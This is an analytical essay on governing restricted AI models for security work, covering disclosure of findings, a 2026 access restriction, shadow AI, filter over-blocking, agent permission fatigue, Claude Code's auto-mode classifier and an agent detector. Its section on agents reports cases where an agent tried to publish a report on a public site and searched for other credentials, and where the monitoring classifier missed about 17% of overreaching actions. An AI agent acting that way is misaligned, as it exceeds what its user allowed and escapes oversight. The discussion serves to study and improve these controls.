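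A reviewer can also remove what the customer doesn't need, such as a working exploit or a mention of a flaw in a third company's product. Anthropic's figures don't measure how well people do this, since its reviewers were checking whether findings were true. This is probably harder than checking findings, because a false finding fails when somebody tries to reproduce it, while a dangerous detail in a correct report looks like good work. Once the customer has the report, no reviewer controls where it goes.

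Review takes a great deal of time. By November Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate findings, and six outside firms had reviewed about one in six of them. The company calls human review the rate-limiting step. It had reported 1,862 findings after this review and sent 3,225 directly to maintainers without it, in some cases because they had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic says that three of its researchers checked a single flaw in the Firefox browser, and that Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the program before they finished submitting it. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, then encouraged them to send everything in bulk without checking each item.

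Mozilla, unlike a dental practice, could sensibly ask for this because it owns the code and employs people who can judge the reports. But a consultant with forty findings and an impatient client may still paste the model's answer under the firm's letterhead, telling herself she will read it properly later. The client gets what looks like finished work, and nobody outside the firm can easily tell that it wasn't reviewed. A firm could reduce the temptation by agreeing with the client to deliver the five most serious findings first.

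### The June 2026 nationality restriction

Reviewing a report before it leaves the firm is a clear task, but a rule that allows access for some colleagues and not others is much harder to follow. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any "foreign person" access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released to the public, was the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the order as applying to such people "wherever located". The definition excluded US citizens and permanent residents but included an engineer in California on a temporary work visa. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the order covered the company's own foreign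 employees.

The US government said it issued the order because Anthropic's models could be diverted to foreign military intelligence, and it named China and Russia among the countries of concern (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic believed the government had reacted to a narrow way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it was dangerous to take away defenders' best tools without a good reason.

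Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. On June 26 the department let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the exemption, which also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days.

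If Anthropic had been able to keep the models running for Americans only, ordinary teamwork would have become risky. A security team of four, for example, might have included one Canadian on a work visa. All four could have used the model on a shared project on Friday morning, but by evening the Canadian would have lost access while still attending the same meetings and reading the same tickets. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) also warned clients about indirect access through internal tools and AI agents that pass requests to a restricted model. If the Canadian used a coding tool without knowing which model it called, that would be an honest mistake rather than a well-intentioned violation.

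Because of the shutdown and the later exemption, few customers' teams can have faced this situation, so the episode illustrates a risk and is not a record of breaches. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada that had used Fable 5, sued the government over the problem.

Could one of the three Americans have shown the Canadian an answer? The order didn't say. As Harvard Law Review notes, it targeted the models and did not mention individual outputs. Legal commentators have taken different views of whether export law reaches outputs anyway:

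- Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates control of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), its outputs and access to it. He thinks the law's definition of technology, which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, arguably covers some outputs.
- Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* is more definite. It argues that existing law looks at what the information is, so a missile schematic is just as controlled in a chat window as in a leaked document.
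- Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that a broad reading of the order could cover foreigners who receive outputs remotely, while a narrow one would concern only the models' offensive abilities.

The Harvard Law Review also cites a 2016 explanation from the export regulator that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily count as releasing it. So a glance at a colleague's screen may have been allowed, but emailing him a working exploit may not have been, perhaps even if an unrestricted model had written it. An engineer can't settle that question quickly, so she will either stop working with her colleague or carry on and hope it is allowed. Most people would probably carry on.

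Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defense companies already use so that foreign employees can keep working with sensitive technology. The plans combine logging, staff screening and training. The June 26 exemption was simpler. It treated an approved organization's employees as a single group but didn't mention contractors. Colleagues at a listed company no longer had to check one another's nationality before using Mythos 5 together.

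### Warning a supplier

The water utility's analyst still has to decide what to send. She has a technical report on the flaw in the billing software and an exploit that confirms it. Suppose 300 other utilities use the same product. Anthropic's program counts independent coordinated disclosure as internal use, so Anthropic's rules let her report the flaw. What she may send now depends on her employer's policy on outputs.

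Under a total ban, nothing leaves the team until the legal department agrees, which takes ten days. The exploit stays secure, but the supplier can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about, so the 300 utilities stay exposed. She may well phone someone she knows at the supplier, which would be a well-intentioned violation, and nobody would have a record of what she said.

With free sharing, she sends the warning tonight to the supplier's support desk, where 200 employees can read it, and attaches everything, including the exploit. If each reader has a 1% chance of passing it on, the formula for lent logins gives about an 87% chance that at least one does. With three named engineers, the chance would be about 3%. Waiting is also risky. If an attacker has a 0.5% chance each day of finding the flaw without help, the chance is about 5% over ten days and about 36% over 90. These rates are invented,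 and the formula has the same weakness as before. But on these figures, ten days of silence are somewhat riskier than telling three engineers immediately, and far less risky than telling the whole support desk.

The remaining option is release by category of output, in which the employer decides in advance who may receive what:

| Output | Who may receive it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| General summary | Anyone | The analyst |
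| Finding that a flaw exists | The supplier, then other utilities that use the software | The analyst, once the supplier knows |
| Full technical report | Named security staff at the supplier | The analyst, after a colleague has read it |
| Working exploit | Nobody outside the team, unless the supplier can't confirm the flaw without it | The team's manager |
| Suggested patch | The supplier | The analyst, after a colleague has tested it |

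She can now send the report this evening, after a colleague has reviewed it for half an hour. Once the supplier replies, she can tell the other utilities to limit access to their billing servers until a patch arrives, without explaining why in detail, and the exploit stays where it is. She has little reason to make the quiet phone call, because the official route is nearly as fast.

Anthropic's public ledger of open-source findings applies a similar principle by releasing details in stages. Before a program's maintainers know about a flaw, the ledger shows only a date and a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding that reveals nothing about it. Once Anthropic has sent its report, the ledger adds the status and severity. The program's name and the type of flaw appear only when the disclosure period ends, and anyone can then check the published details against the hash.

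Applying the categories still takes judgment. A technical report with thorough instructions for confirming a flaw may amount to an exploit, and someone in a hurry will be inclined to put it in the category that needs less approval. The employer would also have to revise the table as public models get better at turning a hint into an attack. Even a general summary can reveal enough to count as a finding, for example if the utility announces a serious flaw in "our billing software" and everyone in the industry knows who supplies it.

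## Moving the work to unapproved tools and settings

The analyst at the water utility asks the restricted model to confirm the flaw in the billing software, and a filter blocks the request. Her tier allows the work, and she needs an answer by tomorrow. She opens another AI model under a personal account, pastes in the same code and finishes there. She hasn't lent her login or strayed from her approved purpose. But a company that has no contract with the utility now has the utility's code. The restricted model's log shows no activity after the blocked request, so a reviewer would probably conclude that she had given up.

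This is displacement, in which a user finishes a task somewhere else because the approved system refuses, delays or lacks a feature. The approved system's controls don't apply there, so its developer can no longer watch for misuse, and the employer no longer knows where its data is. Switching tools isn't always a violation, though. The analyst is within policy if the utility has approved the second model for source code.

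The harm depends on what she moves. The second model is usually no more capable than the restricted one, so moving her question mainly exposes the utility's code. If she moves the restricted model's answer, for example to have another tool turn it into slides, she also sends details of an unrepaired flaw outside the team.

### What research on shadow IT has found

Employees were using unapproved technology, or shadow IT, long before they had chatbots. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) summarizes research showing that departments need tools faster than central IT can supply them, that cloud services and personal devices make such tools easy to get, and that the people who adopt them are rarely malicious. The company then has data with providers it doesn't know about, unbudgeted costs, and legal duties it can't meet for unlisted systems. A 2019 review of 107 studies by Stefan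 Klotz and colleagues concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much shadow IT their companies have.

Shadow IT also has benefits. Some researchers treat it as innovation by users that a company should channel rather than suppress. Daniel Fürstenau and colleagues followed 27 shadow systems after their companies found them. Some companies phased the systems out or replaced them, but others kept them and put the IT team or a business department in charge, which suggests the systems were useful.

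Research on shadow AI, the use of unapproved AI tools for work, is newer and less extensive. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of shadow AI's risks. Fourteen examined data exposure, 11 legal compliance and nine false or unreliable output. These counts show what researchers chose to study, which may differ from what goes wrong most often.

The closest study to the analyst's situation comes from Australia. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 leaders at 27 operators of communications, energy and water services between December 2025 and April 2026. Leaders at 26 of the operators described shadow AI as common, and one guessed that "close to 80 or 90%" of people used it. The researchers didn't survey staff. Employees mostly used public chatbots to draft documents, look up regulations and help with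 code.

The leaders gave familiar reasons for unapproved use, such as pressure to save time and approved tools that arrived late or did too little. Some reasons were specific to regulated utilities. One leader complained of five-year planning cycles, and another of databases from the 1980s. Enthusiastic executives also gave staff the impression that experiments were welcome. Some unapproved use happened within approved software, after a supplier switched on an AI feature that nobody had assessed.

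Approved tools reduced shadow AI without ending it. At one operator, people were already using ChatGPT when the policies arrived, and "the inertia of that has continued". A company that offers a good tool a year late therefore also has to get people out of the habit of using the unapproved one.

### How common shadow AI is

The most quoted figure, from the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), is that 44% of employees admit to using AI against their organization's policies. People often cite it alongside the survey's full sample of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*), but many of those people didn't have a job or didn't use AI at work. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* lists more than 32,000 workers, 58% of whom intentionally used AI at work.

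The 44% is a share of the employees who use AI, made up of 13% who said they broke a policy rarely and 31% who said they did so at least sometimes. Between 58% and 73% of all the workers used AI, depending on whether one counts people who use it only a few times a year, so roughly a quarter to a third of all the workers had broken a policy.

In an anonymous survey conducted from November 2024 to January 2025, about 48% of AI users said they had put company information, such as sales or customer data, into a public tool. Others may have hidden it despite the anonymity. The survey didn't cover people's reasons, but 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to, so ignorance of the rules must explain some of the breaches. Most of today's tools didn't exist when the survey was conducted.

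Technology companies publish figures too, several of which Canale and Soulis collect:

| Company | Who or what it studied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and LinkedIn, 2024 | 31,000 people | 78% of AI users brought their own AI tools to work |
| IBM, 2025 | Organizations that had suffered a data breach | One in five reported a breach involving shadow AI |
| Snyk, 2026 | Nearly 10,000 developers' environments | 50.8% of developers had installed at least one connector that lets an AI agent use other software |
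| Snyk, 2026 | Customers of its own discovery product | Security teams saw about a third of the AI in use |

All of these companies sell AI or security products, so they benefit if customers think shadow AI is widespread and hard to see. This doesn't make their numbers wrong, but IBM's figure leaves out every organization that avoided a breach, and the last row describes companies that had already decided to look for hidden AI.

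None of these studies covered restricted models. Most of the people they describe wanted a chatbot and had a poor one or none. An authorized user of a restricted model already has one of the most capable systems available, so she has less reason to look for a more capable one elsewhere. But she does the kind of work that safety filters are built to stop, so she probably gets more refusals than someone who writes marketing copy.

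### When safeguards block approved work

Anthropic warns approved users that it may still block work their tier allows. It advises a blocked user to ask an administrator whether access is switched on, then to check that she is in the right workspace and that the task falls within her tier. None of these checks helps if the filter blocked the task by mistake.

Helton (2026), a practitioner, describes having a request blocked in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. In April 2026 he asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help him find interesting patterns in the new settings for git hooks, scripts that a version-control program runs automatically. A filter blocked the question as prohibited cyber content and referred him to the verification program, which approved him a few days later. The case shows that a blocked question can look ordinary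 to the person who asked it, but it doesn't show how the filters treat approved users, because Helton wasn't one yet.

The wait for approval matters as much as the block itself, because a user can open another model in seconds. Anthropic now aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, though Red Team decisions are taking longer because of high demand.

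Even an accurate filter will mostly block honest people if nearly all its users are honest. Suppose approved users send a million requests, of which 100 are malicious. A filter that catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks only 1% of the others will block 90 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, so more than 99% of its blocks are mistakes. These figures are invented, but vetting is meant to make malicious users rare, so mistaken blocks should far outnumber correct ones wherever vetting works.

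An analyst who has been blocked twenty times, each time by mistake, will reasonably expect the next block to be a mistake too. She starts to treat refusals as software faults rather than warnings, and people work around faults without much guilt. The developer can't simply remove the filter, because the 90 attacks might do more damage than all the lost hours. But it can loosen the filter for vetted users, as access programs do, and give them a quick way to challenge a block, so that they have less reason to switch to an unapproved tool.

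### Agents and the habit of approving

An AI agent runs a model in a loop with tools that let it edit files, run commands and contact other services. It acts with the permissions of the person who started it, so if an analyst can delete the billing database, her agent usually can too.

An agent can also move work to an unapproved tool or setting without the user asking it to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company where an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another case where an agent hit a login error and began searching for other credentials.

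Claude Code's original safeguard was to ask users, by default, to approve every command and file change. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and by August the figure was 97%. The high rate alone is weak evidence that users approve requests without reviewing them carefully, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. Stronger evidence is that the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting a task. A plan appears once and describes the whole task, while a user may see hundreds of permission requests.

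Anthropic then tested attention directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

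The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing at stake, so people may be more careful in real projects. Anthropic also had a product to promote. The decline within sessions is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were equally low at the start. Each request takes a moment's effort, as in the compliance budget, and testers seem to put much less effort into the fiftieth than the first.

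Other users switch off the permission checks altogether, as happens at the start of a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules to approve some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost anything. The product offers these settings, so using them breaks a rule only if the employer requires the checks. But an analyst who uses these settings with a restricted model removes her own review of an agent whose safeguards the developer has already loosened.

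One redesign is a sandbox, an isolated space where the agent can do little damage. It is safe, but somebody has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network break the isolation. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative in which a classifier makes most of the decisions. The company made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from August 14.

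In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in its own project without any check. Most other actions go to the classifier, which has a fast first stage that favors blocking and a slower second stage that reconsiders only the flagged actions. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions by its staff, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second reduced wrong blocks to 0.4%. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user. Auto mode also sets aside the broadest rules that users wrote to avoid approval prompts.

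The classifier blocked 89% of the planted commands. It did slightly worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, missing about nine (17%). In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

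Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for anyone who actually reads every request, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Much of the work in the higher access tiers involves such changes. Based on the figures, it seems better to ask people about fewer, larger decisions. The analyst could approve the plan for a test and the list of servers it may touch, and leave the routine commands to the classifier.

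### A detector for unapproved agents

An employer can configure only the agents it knows about. The Australian leaders reported no shadow agents, but they may have been unable to detect them. Snyk's figures suggest that agents are common on developers' machines.

Canale and Soulis argue that unapproved agents could multiply, because an agent can leave behind scripts and automations that nobody approved, and some of these call a model and create more. In their model, the number of such tools *X* changes each month according to

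*X*<sub>next</sub> = (1 − *δ* + *σφ*)*X* + *ρA*

where *A* is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent and *ρ* is the number of tools each of them creates. The company removes, or employees abandon, a share *δ* of the existing tools. A share *φ* are agents themselves, and each of those creates *σ* more. If *σφ* is larger than *δ*, the total grows exponentially.

In the paper's illustrative example, existing tools add 10% to the total each month. If 5% of tools disappear each month, the total grows without limit, but if 15% disappear, it settles at ten tools per employee. Nobody has measured *σ*, and Canale and Soulis don't claim that any organization has passed the threshold. A company can't deliberately remove a tool it hasn't found.

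Canale and Soulis's open-source program, Agent Detector, checks Windows laptops for agents once an hour. The tested version was released in November 2026. Agents are hard to detect because they behave much like other software. For example, a program that installs code packages also keeps a connection open and runs commands. Any agent could have what Canale and Soulis call a behavioral twin, which is the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. A detector that relies only on behavior can't tell them apart, so it either misses the agent or flags the twin. Agent Detector therefore also checks which service a program contacts, using a catalog of 39 tools and 184 addresses of AI services. It doesn't read prompts or files.

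Canale and Soulis tested it on one laptop with 12 artificial agents and nine harmless programs, three of which were behavioral twins. They ran the whole test five times and counted the majority result:

| Detection method | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names only | 0 | 0 |
| Behavior of scripting programs | 9 | 4 |
| Behavior of any program | 10 | 4 |
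| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioral methods flagged all three twins. Agent Detector's perfect score overstates how well it works, as the paper notes. Two of the agents turned up in only three of the five runs, and the program found 11 of the 12 when it had administrator rights. Canale and Soulis had also corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results on the same test. With so few agents, the true detection rate on similar ones could be as low as 74%.

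The bigger limitation is that the detector scanned each artificial agent seconds after it started, when it was easiest to detect. Many AI services share internet addresses with unrelated sites, so the detector has to identify them by the name a program looked up. Windows stores that name for only one to five minutes, so an hourly scan will usually miss a long-running connection to one of these services. The detector also missed an agent that ran for five seconds and one that ran inside a virtual machine. In a separate trial with an agent that worked in bursts, 15 of 40 scans at random moments (38%) detected it.

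Hourly scans can still be useful if people use an agent regularly. Suppose an employee runs an unapproved agent for 20 minutes a day. An hourly scan has a one-in-three chance of falling within those 20 minutes and, if it does, a 38% chance of detecting the agent, which gives a daily detection chance of about 13%. Over 20 working days, the chance of at least one detection is about 93%. An analyst who uses an unapproved agent only once, on a bad evening, will probably go undetected.

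When the detector finds an unapproved tool, it shows the user a notice instead of blocking the tool. The notice gives the tool's name, a link to the company's AI policy and a contact address, and the user must tick a box to close it. Canale and Soulis reason that most of these users mean well and may not know that a policy exists, and that blocking would push them toward personal devices. The notice returns after every scan until the tool is removed. Canale and Soulis haven't tested whether the notice changes anyone's behavior. Given how people treat permission requests, some will surely learn to tick the box without reading the notice.

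### The argument over bans

Many writers on shadow AI hold that bans don't work, and they often cite Bello and Hastings, whose model found that prohibition leaves risk close to where it started. The result follows almost entirely from how they define prohibition. Their model has five levels of governance and counts how many of seven types of technical control are active at each, such as software that stops confidential files from leaving the company. If *T* is the share of the seven in use, the remaining gap in protection is

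0.77 × (1 − 0.9*T*)

At the prohibition level, the company has a written ban and no technical controls, so *T* is zero and the gap stays at 0.77. At the top level, with all seven controls, the gap falls to 0.08. The formula has no term for how employees respond to a ban, so the unchanged gap shows only that a rule without enforcement adds no enforcement. Bello and Hastings say that their model is not empirical, but Canale and Soulis cite it as showing that prohibition alone doesn't solve the problem.

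The observed evidence is more interesting. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 67% of AI users whose employer had banned generative AI admitted to uploading sensitive or copyrighted material, compared with 56% where there was a policy and 33% where there was none. The survey report takes this as a sign that bans may be ineffective. But these are percentages of people who use AI, and anyone whom a ban persuaded to stop has dropped out of the count. Here is how two companies of the same size might compare:

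| | No policy | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Employees who use AI at work | 600 | 200 |
| Share of those who upload such material | 33% | 67% |
| Employees who upload such material | 198 | 134 |

Only the two percentages come from the survey. In this example, the ban prevents about a third of the uploading, even though the people who defy it upload at twice the rate. A ban that halved the number of AI users would make almost no difference, and a weaker one would look harmful. The published figures are not enough to tell which of these happened.

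Some companies ban AI after a leak, so leaks may also cause bans. Samsung allowed its staff to use ChatGPT in 2023, and within about twenty days three engineers had given it confidential material, including source code. Samsung banned such tools only after these leaks, though people sometimes cite the case as an argument against bans.

In the Australian interviews, the only operator that reported no shadow AI had blocked unapproved tools early and comprehensively. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that most other leaders doubted blocking would work, since staff can use their own phones, which the company can't monitor. The operator's blocking may have worked, or it may have moved the use to where its leaders couldn't see it. A single case can't settle this, but it counts against the claim that bans always fail.

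A ban seems easiest to justify when one breach could do serious and lasting damage, and when the company can enforce it and offer another way to do the work. Every operator in the Australian study had blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese AI service, on government advice. Staff lost little because they had plenty of other chatbots to choose from. Several operators also blocked public tools only after they had an approved one.

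A company can also restrict access to the data instead of the tool. Bello and Hastings describe a community bank where an employee used a personal account and device to upload customers' names and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank later blocked such applications on its network, but this wouldn't have stopped someone using a personal device. It also tightened access to the data, which might have prevented the upload.

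A ban on putting unrepaired flaws or working exploits into any unapproved tool would be much easier for the water utility to defend than a ban on all outside AI, which would be hard to enforce and would annoy people who only want help with an email. The narrower ban covers a handful of people who understand the reason for it, and a single breach could expose every utility that runs the same billing software. The analyst will still need another model when the restricted one wrongly refuses her question, so the utility should approve one for that work before it announces the ban.

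## How repeated shortcuts become normal practice

If the water utility doesn't approve a second model, the analyst will probably go back to her personal account the next time a filter blocks her, because it worked before and nobody complained. A new colleague learns the habit from her in his first week and assumes it is the normal way to deal with a refusal. Her manager notices that her tests finish on time and plans the next project around that pace, which makes anyone who follows the written rule look slow.

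Safety researchers use the term "drift" for this gradual movement of everyday practice away from the written rule. Kirlappos and colleagues' interviews on shadow security at the energy company include two examples. One employee described getting a blocked attachment past the company's filter by asking the sender to change the file's extension, which was "the first trick that was taught to me". Another described a man who joined a team, used other people's logins for about four months, and got his own access only when he was about to leave. Neither person had to make a fresh decision to break a rule, because colleagues had already made these shortcuts part of the job. Individual motives therefore explain the first violation better than later, routine ones.

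### Four accounts of drift

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, draws on decades of research at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory to explain why well-protected systems still have severe accidents. He pictures work as moving within three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload, and unsafe work. People vary how they work from day to day, more or less at random. But workers find ways that take less effort, and managers push for ways that cost less. Both pressures move work away from the first two boundaries and toward the third, although nobody has decided to make it less safe.

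Layers of protection make it hard to notice shortcuts becoming normal practice. When several defenses guard against the same accident, breaching one has no visible effect. Whether the breach is dangerous depends on whether other people have weakened the remaining defenses. An engineer who lends his login may assume that somebody still reads the security alerts, while the person responsible for reading them assumes that only approved users can log in.

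Rasmussen's main evidence is a set of industrial disasters, including Chernobyl, the Bhopal chemical leak and the capsizing of a British ferry off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. For the ferry, he traces separate decisions about equipment, cargo, passenger numbers and the timetable. Each decision made sense to the people who made it, but none of them could see the whole situation. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* later reproduced the drift in a computer simulation. The simulation shows that the theory is consistent, but because it is built on Rasmussen's assumptions, it can't show how often real workplaces drift.

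The best-known account comes from the US space program. Vaughan's *System Effects* compares the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Challenger broke up after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. The design did not allow for any O-ring damage, yet it had occurred on 14 of the 24 earlier flights, according to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a teaching page on risk engineering. Engineers investigated each time and tried repairs, such as a heat-resistant putty. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

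Vaughan calls the process the normalization of deviance. Engineers judged new damage against what they had accepted last time rather than against the original design, so the standard moved a little with each flight. The warnings were also ambiguous. A flight without damage might follow one with damage, which suggested that the problem was over. Some incidents were so unusual that nobody expected them to recur, and others became so frequent that they seemed to confirm the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

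Her evidence is unusually detailed. It includes NASA's own records and interviews about Challenger, and she later worked on the staff of the board that investigated Columbia. But the evidence covers only one organization, and it isn't strictly about violations, because NASA's staff were convinced that they had followed all the rules. The theory therefore fits an administrator who follows procedure when renewing the same doubtful access every quarter better than it fits an analyst who lends her password.

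Scott Snook developed the idea of practical drift, which he defines as "the slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure", in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He studied a 1994 accident in which two American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Separate groups adapt a central rule to their own work, and repetition makes each adaptation seem legitimate. This causes little trouble while the groups work apart, but it becomes dangerous when they suddenly depend on one another, because each expects the others to be following the original rule. The helicopter crews had become used to entering the zone before the fighters had swept it, while the fighter pilots expected to be the first aircraft there.

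A team that shares a login to a restricted model is in a similar position. Its members know that the name in the log may be wrong, but the developer's investigators don't. This matters only when the investigators need to find out quickly who used the model.

Snook's theory rests on a close study of a single accident. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, explains the same accident with a different model, which attributes it to inadequate control at each level of the organization. If both theories fit the facts, the accident gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

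René Amalberti and colleagues adapted Rasmussen's model to hospitals in *Violations and migrations in health care* (2006). They argue that violations are unavoidable because working conditions change faster than the rules. Staff move from the official way of working to practices that break the rules but that everyone tolerates. They may then stay there, return to the official way, or drift further until harm occurs. Of the four accounts, this one leaves the most room for drift to stop before anything goes wrong. It recommends different responses at different stages: relaxing rules that don't fit, getting colleagues to check one another, and restricting the few individuals who go much further than everyone else.

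Their paper proposes a framework without testing it, but the same four researchers later tracked compliance with a real rule. In *The natural lifespan of a safety policy*, Maurice, Auroy and colleagues (2010) studied an anesthesia department that had begun requiring doctors to record, the day before surgery, which drugs they planned to use. The researchers checked 717 patient records from before the rule, just after it, and six and twelve months later. The doctors did not know the study's design. Compliance reached 86% for some items at first and then fell. A major trigger for the decline was a senior colleague who didn't comply.

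This study is better evidence of drift than any of the disasters, because the researchers began observing before they knew the outcome. But it covers only one department and one record-keeping rule, and a blank entry in a file is much less serious than a leaked exploit.

An employer would check different things under each account. Suppose a red team has been sharing logins for a year. Rasmussen would look at the team's workload and deadlines, and Vaughan would look at the quarterly reviews that approved its access. Snook would look for another group that still relies on the logs, and Amalberti would ask how much sharing the managers already tolerate. A company could make all four checks in an afternoon, and the findings might well differ between teams.

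### When newcomers never learn the rule

The senior doctor's influence fits research on groups. *Employees are not the weakest link* (Dennis, 2024) applies research on workplace accidents to information security and argues that compliance depends as much on the workgroup as on the individual. People adopt their colleagues' practices partly to fit in. On a red team of 25, the most respected researcher's habits probably influence how others work more than the policy document does.

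It is less certain that the sight of broken rules alone leads people to break more of them. Churruca, Ellis and Braithwaite (2018), in *‘Broken hospital windows’*, consider applying to hospitals the criminological theory that visible disorder encourages further disorder. They find the idea plausible enough to study but do not show that it is true. Many access violations are also nearly invisible. Only two people need to know about a lent password, whereas the whole ward can see a foam cup over a sensor.

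As people copy a shortcut, a well-intentioned violation can also turn into ignorance of the rule within two or three changes of staff. The analyst who first uses her personal account knows that she is breaking a rule. The colleague who learns the habit from her may not, and the person he trains almost certainly won't. *Tools for the investigation of adverse events*, a review of how hospitals investigate harm, notes that many professionals don't regard routine violations as intentional acts. If people no longer know the rule, a survey that asks them to admit to breaking rules would record fewer violations, even though their behavior hadn't changed.

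### What forty uneventful shortcuts teach

Drift doesn't require carelessness. Someone who learns from experience in a perfectly reasonable way can end up in the same place.

Suppose the analyst begins by expecting trouble from 1 in 10 shortcuts. A statistician could describe her belief as a Beta(1, 9) distribution, which treats her as if she had already seen ten shortcuts, one of which went wrong. Each new experience simply adds to the count. After *n* uneventful shortcuts her belief is Beta(1, 9 + *n*), and the chance of trouble that she expects next time is

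1 / (10 + *n*)

After 40 uneventful shortcuts, she expects trouble in 1 of 50. Suppose each shortcut saves her 30 minutes, and she loses a working day of 480 minutes when trouble occurs. These figures are invented.

| Uneventful shortcuts so far | Chance of trouble she expects | Average cost to her per shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 48 minutes |
| 7 | 1 in 17 | 28 minutes |
| 40 | 1 in 50 | 10 minutes |
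| 90 | 1 in 100 | 5 minutes |

At first, the user thinks the shortcut's risks outweigh the 30 minutes it saves, so she takes it only on bad days. After taking it seven times without incident, she thinks it is worthwhile on any day. A newcomer who watches colleagues share logins all week without incident could reach the same conclusion before breaking any rules himself.

Even a bad experience may not change her mind. If the next shortcut after those 40 goes wrong, her estimate rises only to about 1 in 25. The average cost is then 19 minutes, still less than she saves. (Real people tend to react more strongly than this to a fright, at least for a while.)

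Her arithmetic is correct, and she may be right about how often trouble occurs. But the trouble she has in mind is mostly minor, such as a locked account or an awkward conversation. Suppose that 1 in 100 cases of trouble is instead the theft of an exploit, and that other people spend 10,000 hours repairing the damage. At her own estimate of 1 in 50, a theft follows 1 in 5,000 shortcuts. Each shortcut then adds an average of two hours of repair work, four times what it saves her, and other people do almost all of it.

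She can't learn this from her own experience. If the true rate of theft is 1 in 5,000 shortcuts, she has a 99% chance of seeing none in 40 shortcuts. If the rate is ten times higher, she still has a 92% chance. At the lower rate, if 200 users take 40 shortcuts each, the chance of at least one theft is about 80%, yet nearly all of them could truthfully report that nothing serious had happened to them.

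The calculation also assumes that she notices when something goes wrong. An intruder who copies an API key from a chat has no reason to tell her, so some of her 40 shortcuts may have led to incidents she never noticed. Dennis points out that people see little reward for taking care, because success in security means that incidents don't occur. For the same reason, they get little feedback when they stop taking care. The risk can also change. If another team stops reading alerts, her forty-first shortcut is riskier than her fortieth, and she couldn't know that from her own experience.

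### Is drift visible only afterward?

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects that people may depart from procedure as often before safe outcomes as before accidents. After an accident, investigators go through the preceding weeks, find broken rules and conclude that following them would have prevented the accident. Suppose an inquiry into ten leaks from restricted models finds that eight of the teams involved shared logins. If eight in ten teams without a leak also share logins, the finding is not evidence that shared logins caused the leaks. Inquiries normally collect only the first figure.

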